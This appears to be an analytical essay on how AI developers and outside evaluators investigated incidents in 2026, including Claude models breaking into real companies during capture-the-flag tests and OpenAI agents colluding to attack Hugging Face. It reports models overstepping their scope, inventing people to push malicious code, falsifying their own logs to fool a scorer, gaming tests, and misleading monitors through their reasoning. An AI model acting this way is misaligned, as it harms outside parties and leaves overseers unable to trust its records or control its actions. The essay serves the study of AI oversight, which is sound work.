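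Fixing the leaks may not be enough to preserve the evidence. Redwood points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, so a tendency to omit information could pass from one model to the next. Grading only a model's answers can also change how it reasons. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models are becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning.

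### Looking for faults without an incident

An ordinary incident review would probably never have found these leaks. A model that has learned to leave out an embarrassing sentence still answers questions and finishes tasks, and users don't complain about a sentence they never expected to see. Unlike in the GitLab incident, no data disappeared. The surfacing rate from the earlier calculation was close to zero, so a clean incident record would have provided almost no evidence that graders were seeing only what they should.

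OpenAI found its leaks by searching past training for a particular fault, and METR helped uncover the confusion over Opus 4 by asking questions, so neither discovery depended on harm occurring first. This is closer to the hospital studies in which researchers reviewed patients' charts than to a root cause analysis. Developers who keep their training records can also run a detector over every past episode, whereas a hospital can't go back and watch every double check its staff have made.

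Anthropic's repeated leaks resemble the case of the hospital that put a wrong lens into a second patient a year after reviewing the first mistake. Each organisation addressed one cause of a failure and missed another. But the hospital's second mistake happened despite its new protocol and posters, so those measures had failed. Anthropic's larger error was already present in Opus 4.6 when the company reported the smaller one, so it can't show that the repair failed. It suggests instead that Anthropic had searched too narrowly. The leaks in later models look more like recurrences, although some may be older faults that nobody had found.

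The comparison also fails for incident counts, because the number of known leaks at Anthropic depends on how hard it looks. A patient with the wrong lens will probably notice, so a hospital that sees more such cases has some reason to think its care is getting worse. When one report lists six affected models, Anthropic's training may have become sloppier, or its search may have improved. Redwood's praise for OpenAI shows how easily outsiders can misread a lack of disclosures. OpenAI had less to disclose before it ran the detector, but its training was no cleaner.

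Other faults at Anthropic suggest the problem goes beyond leaked reasoning. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Claude helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people exchanged 133 million messages with the models in that time, and Anthropic acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Anthropic also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data had been wrongly configured for several generations of models. Staff discovered this fault while investigating a recent model's worrying behaviour, so waiting for symptoms does sometimes reveal a fault, but it can take a long time.

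Active search also misses some faults, because a detector finds only the kinds its designers thought of. OpenAI's detector can tell when a grader sees a model's reasoning directly, but it would not detect a habit inherited from an older model. A company can at least plant faults of the kinds a detector is meant to find and measure how well it finds them. Anthropic did this in April with a key part of a different system, which monitors training for models that cheat to earn reward. For about 90% of the types of cheating tested, the monitor detected the cheating often enough that Anthropic would have treated it as a severe problem. One type it did not reliably detect involved a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

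## Anthropic's two reviews of the same break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for a more dangerous kind of fault. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic wanted to know whether its own models had done anything similar. It began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.)

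Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Anthropic had investigated the same events differently.

### The three break-ins

All three break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

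- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the data from its assigned target, found a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that instead. It did this in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. It went looking for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

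| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 July | 9 September |
| Time since the search began | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| Test and training records searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Break-ins found | 3 | 4 |
| Evidence about the models | Their actions and visible reasoning | Also replays, follow-up questions and analysis of internal activity |
| Diagnosis | Mainly an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness, exposed by an operational failure |

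### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic first concluded that the models believed the real internet was a simulation, because they regularly called it one in their visible reasoning. The exercise required them to attack a simulated company. If they were honestly mistaken, the obvious remedy was to seal the tests off from the internet properly.

The weak step was inferring what the models believed from what they wrote. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

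The first review already contained evidence against its own conclusion, so haste doesn't fully explain the mistake. Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic said the model's conduct fell short of ideal, but still diagnosed the problem as operational.

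Hindsight bias probably makes that decision look worse than it was. A fairer comparison is with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. On 28 July it discovered a similar incident in its own tests, and it published its *Incident Report* a week later. The institute wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. So a team working just as fast could leave the question open.

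Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. In September the company defined the two problems more precisely. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

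Anthropic still thinks the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been sealed, but it no longer thinks the models' part in them was the smaller problem. Both explanations can be correct, as with the missing wristband and the crowded ward in Card's hospital example.

### A replay of Mythos 5's decision

The most useful new evidence came from replays. In a replay, researchers re-run a model from a point in a recorded incident, often after changing the evidence the model sees. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from its 67th action, when the model was about to commit to publishing the package.

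1. Researchers cut the transcript just before that action, so the model would have the same history in front of it as in the original run.
2. They edited the latest output or inserted a new one. In some replays it contained signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates. In others it contained signs that they were fake, and in a third group they changed nothing.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue for five turns. Another Claude model made up the responses from outside systems, so nothing reached the internet.
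4. An AI grader recorded whether Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, and whether it acted outside the test environment.

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the target was fake, signs that the target was real should have made it more cautious. With those signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, compared with 11% without them. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. In one replay it wrote that the target "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

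Mythos 5 did respond when researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. It never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This fits biased reasoning better than an honest mistake, because the model seems to have given some weight to whether its target was real but stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt.

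Anthropic also tested whether a reminder of the rules would help. Researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the message came last, 55% when the model had taken one more turn since the message, and 40% after three more turns.

In July Anthropic suggested that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But in later simulated exercises that did state the scope, and had no solution within it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Clear instructions are still worth writing, but they are a weaker fix than the first review implied.

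Replays also have limits. The model resumes with its earlier misbehaviour in the transcript, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic also relied on AI graders and could not check every label by hand. The company is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the 88% and the 11%, because a grader that is slightly too strict or too lenient should affect both figures.

### Different faults in the other two models

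Replays of the other break-ins gave different results. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, so further signs that the company was real made no difference. Its main fault was assuming it had permission. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases it only read data. A direct note from the operator stopped it entirely.

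In July, the internal research model was the most encouraging case because it was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic later replayed the model from the moment it recognised the real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic now thinks the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

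This shows the risk of learning from a single incident. A reviewer with only the original transcript could see one good outcome but could not tell how typical it was. Reviewers of human decisions are nearly always in the same position.

### Evidence from questions and internal activity

Anthropic also ran something close to a blind review. It showed each output that Mythos 5 had seen during the break-in to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, treated it as part of a simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so when that would have undermined its plan.

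Next, the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, in about 15% by its 250th action, and in almost none when the package went out.

The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. Both figures are low. An overseer who interrupts a run to ask "is this safe?" would be relying on the kind of answer that this experiment gives reason to doubt.

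Finally, Anthropic examined the numbers the model computes as it works, using a tool that translates them into short English descriptions. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

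### How the break-ins went unnoticed

No complaint or alarm alerted Anthropic to any of these break-ins. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The public repository's security system removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only by searching. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

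The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering records for METR. The tests included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

That case makes the operational failures look worse. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish, and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the stop command from working. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into another organisation's machine.

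Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and no others of similar or worse severity.

It is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents, but four are too few to measure its reliability well. A search that detects only 47% of break-ins would still find all four about one time in twenty. The test was also easy, because the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like. Planting a few dozen varied, invented break-ins among the transcripts would have given a much better estimate of the search's detection rate.

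Anthropic's routine monitoring would not have filled the gap. The company ran one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

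The monitor had taken the model's account of its situation at face value, much the same mistake Anthropic made in its first review. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's break-in, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and look closely at any case where the results differ.

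Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch these break-ins. But it built them after the break-ins, so they still need testing on incidents their designers haven't seen.

### The UK institute's incident

UK AISI's incident had a different operational cause, since the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as was then its normal practice. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

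The institute's security team noticed when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the misbehaviour had gone on for up to three days. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The institute knew how many runs it had made and reviewed all of them, so it could report a rate, which incident reviews usually lack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

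In October the institute published its own replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During long tasks a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating, directly or indirectly, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model resume, with simulated responses, or asked it about its situation.

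With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions rather than in the model's own summary, so the three runs may overstate how often the model would disobey. The results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one unambiguous line was enough. The reminder experiment suggests this may be because Anthropic's line was in the latest output, whereas the institute's statements were in a summary that got further back in the context as the model kept working for up to 50 turns.

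Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Mythos 5 did stand out for its bad arguments. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was artificial because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. The researchers catalogued 15 such invalid arguments across the models they tested. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion.

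### Whether newer models are better

Both organisations built wider sets of simulated exercises to see whether newer Claude models would do the same.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: any severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

They agree that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the three. The figures for the newer models differ greatly, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of behaviour and used an automated tester that tries to provoke them. None of these percentages measures how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

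The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. In September, Anthropic suggested that better training was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well when it doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations still disagreed about the cause in October, although they had shared their findings throughout.

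Simulated tests are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 was wrong to call the internet a simulation during the real incidents, but the same claim would be true in a simulated replay, so the researchers can't simply count it as a sign of the original problem. A proper test would require letting a model attack real people, which they can't reasonably do.

### The people who ran the tests

By October, researchers had done hundreds of re-runs with Mythos 5 but had studied the human decisions behind the incidents far less. Someone at Anthropic or Irregular left the internet connection open, and nobody checked it. Anthropic ran its exercises without saying where the models could look for the data. The UK institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The published reviews acknowledge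 these failures but don't explain how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose or how often such checks fail.

One reason is that a model is much easier to experiment on than a person. Researchers can return it to its 67th action with no memory of what followed, change one line, and repeat this a hundred times. An engineer who approved the test set-up can't forget how it turned out. The model's transcript also contains everything it read, but there may be no record of what the engineer looked at before approving the test.

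Reviewers could give the same set-up to engineers who haven't heard about the incident and count how many notice the open connection. That would show how easy the fault was to miss, but not why the original engineer missed it. Suitable engineers would also be hard to find now, because anyone who runs cybersecurity tests for AI models has probably learned to check the connection first.

Investigators risk concentrating on whatever they can replay. Anthropic's second review describes the models far better than its first, but it adds little about the people. In both organisations, the remedies on the human side were mostly new controls. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and changes to how staff make decisions about risk. Limits and automatic blocks are strong fixes, but they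 don't show how good the staff's judgment was or whether it has improved.

Some human decisions can still be audited without asking anyone to repeat them. In August Anthropic disclosed that its automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company could measure this direct failure of human oversight by re-examining a random sample of dismissed warnings. Anthropic said it was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, but gave no error rate.

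The best human performance in either set of incidents came from an outsider, the open-source maintainer who refused the malicious code even though the invented people urged its approval. The institute was right to credit this vigilance and to call the margin narrow in several cases. One refusal can't show how many other maintainers would have done the same.

### What the second review left open

Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. It first examined reinforcement learning, where mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. These became less common as training went on, so the reward signal did not obviously encourage them. Many of the practice tasks take place in simulations, and Anthropic raises the possibility that this taught the model to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

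Its best lead involves Anthropic's choice between two trained versions of Mythos 5. Only one had practised on tasks designed to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

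An experiment partly supports this view. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, so the tasks seem to help. But this set was larger than the one Anthropic had left out, and the two original versions also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much leaving out the tasks contributed.

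The choice resembles OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update, since in both cases people weighed a weak warning against a model that users seemed to prefer. Anthropic candidly explains the reasons for its choice, but readers can't tell from one bad choice how often its staff make such mistakes.

It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 in any sense knew that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The UK institute has the same difficulty, because most of its evidence about the models' reasons comes from the models themselves, and it lacks the detailed training information needed to test its explanations. The January break-in has received only a preliminary assessment, and Anthropic has asked METR to investigate all four break-ins independently.

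## An outside investigation at OpenAI

Anthropic and the UK institute each investigated their own tests first. OpenAI did the same after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it also let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done.

The break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, reached the open internet, and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It also reports that OpenAI took at least a week after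 the first misbehaviour to discover that its own agents were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, which had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4. The third was Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

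### What the agents did and why

In ExploitGym's exercises, the specified flaw does not let an attacker into perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure, so an agent assigned one of those programs could succeed only by cheating.

On the evening of 8 July, one such agent left a message asking for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and one agent with a large computing budget was directing the work of hundreds of others.

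The agents worked out almost at once how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. They held off submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

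This finding corrected the first public accounts, which described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions. A developer who believed those accounts might have restricted access to its answer keys, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the message board during it, more than 90% quickly joined. Agents recognised in their visible reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they expected it to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others.

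The evidence about conduct is strong, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The evidence about motives is weaker, since it comes largely from what the agents wrote. Anthropic based its first diagnosis on that kind of evidence and had to withdraw it, partly because of replays. Wijk and colleagues could not replay the main model, an unreleased research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either. Still, the agents' behaviour fits their stated motive fairly well, because they put most of their effort into the scorer even though they could already produce the answers.

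### The questions outside the agreement

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither period. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incidents, describes a more capable model's break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July as "far scarier and more serious". It also argues that outsiders know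 about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company.

The agreement also excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, or whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask whether human oversight had worked.

At least one human decision in their timeline deserved the question. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system that supplies software packages, and were already using the system to leave one another messages. On 4 July their heavy use caused an outage, which led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the fault that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart. By the following afternoon agents were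 communicating through the new copy.

Someone at OpenAI judged on 7 July that it was safe to continue. That person may have known about the messages and thought that wiping them was enough, which would suggest poor judgment about the risk. Or they may have known only about the outage, which would suggest that news of the messages had not reached them. A review of human oversight would try to find out which was true, and how often OpenAI had restarted tests on similar evidence without trouble.

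It is also unclear what ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably shut them down, but they don't know what. It was probably not an overseer responding to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

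OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as the outside investigation, says the company examined why its safeguards failed and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see this report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its oversight failed.

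### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In Tempe, investigators could use video and logs to correct the operator's account of her own actions. The investigators at OpenAI had a harder problem because some agents had learned to put false entries in their own logs.

Agents had deliberately falsified records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%. This technique could make an agent appear to take one action while it took another. In the cases the investigators found, the agents were testing the technique on a small scale, and the false entries were easy to spot. At least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts in some way.

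The 7% is a minimum, because obvious fakes are much easier to find than careful ones. The fakes that were found are likely to be the crudest, just as reported incidents tend to be the most visible mistakes. Wijk and colleagues searched for subtler examples and found none, but could not rule them out.

Somewhat reassuringly, whenever the agents discussed falsifying records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post on the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But an investigator who relies on a false record will be misled whatever the agent's reason for falsifying it. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. One way would be to keep a second record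 of each agent's actions on a system the agent can't reach, and compare it with the first.

Missing records were less of a problem than they might have been, partly because the investigators kept asking for more transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to find agents that attacked and miss those that only read the messages or refused to help. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board in any way, including some from the first set.

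To test how complete the records were, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 supports the 95% figure only roughly, since even finding all 100 transcripts would give 95% confidence only that the true share was above about 97%. Few incident reviews test their own evidence this way, although it takes little work.

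### An AI model as the investigators' reader

Three people could not have read this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, with about $400,000 in free credits from the company. Teams of AI agents searched the transcripts, picked out passages for people to check, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

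Wijk and colleagues report that their AI reader made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI reader did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

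Neither reader stated a plain falsehood, and the investigators had no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose. But they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied elsewhere in its analysis, and were not confident they would have noticed. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated.

The second reader was not an independent check, because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. A model from another developer might have helped, but OpenAI would have had an obvious reason not to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. The investigators checked some of the work by hand, which was difficult because a short passage makes little sense without its context. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors.

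The investigators did not publish a miss rate for their AI readers. They could have estimated one by having people read a few dozen randomly chosen stretches of transcript, each with its full context, and count the deceptions the model had missed or played down. This would have taken time from the rest of a six-day investigation, but a longer one should include it. Investigations on this scale will probably continue to depend on AI readers. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without them would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

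### A precedent with restrictions

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and there are good reasons to agree. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still going on, gave them over a thousand transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and invited them back twice when they said the data were incomplete. The extra visits changed the findings considerably. For example, the investigators had read a recurring label in the messages as a phase of a project, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. The investigators also reached some conclusions that were unfavorable to OpenAI.

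Other people think the terms were too restrictive for the investigation to count as independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and computing credits, and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators also edited the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Most importantly, OpenAI could decide whether to invite outside investigators after the next incident.

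Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this last point affected them. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. METR doesn't need OpenAI's money, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it could only get OpenAI's transcripts from OpenAI.

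The redactions seem to have done limited damage. Wijk and colleagues were free to say where OpenAI had removed something important, and they report that it removed nothing important beyond the places they marked. The restrictions on scope matter more, because they kept the investigators from examining some questions at all. The NTSB, by contrast, could choose to examine how Uber supervised its operators, and it found serious faults.

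On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described a fuller kind of investigation than the one that followed. The table compares the two, using The Decoder's summary of METR's proposal.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
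| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Establish which safeguards were active | Effectiveness of safeguards out of scope |
| Judge whether planned fixes address the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining, to see whether the behaviour changes.

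Even the full proposal focuses on the models. An investigator would learn which safeguards were on and why the agents misbehaved, but could answer all of the proposal's questions without learning how well OpenAI's staff judge alerts or decide on restarts.

### More access and more redactions at Anthropic

METR has since gained much deeper access to Anthropic. In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four break-ins. No findings seem to have appeared so far. METR's list of its own posts contained no report on the break-ins as of 23 November 2026, but the list is incomplete, since it leaves out the Hugging Face investigation.

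In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

METR's recent publications on Anthropic show how the terms of outside reviews can differ. One covered part of Anthropic's August risk report, under an older arrangement that let the company veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they saw relatively little that Anthropic might want to hide.

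For the other, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw internal performance data, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

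That is a legitimate reason, and the redactions don't mean METR was wrong. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Even so, readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but it can also leave them with more evidence they aren't allowed to share.

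### What an audit would have to examine

All of this access depended on a developer's consent, but Illinois will soon require some outside scrutiny by law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a law signed in July 2026 as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and, because they are annual, do not depend on an incident coming to light, an important advantage over the reviews in the earlier cases.

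Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, is wary of such plans and worries in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

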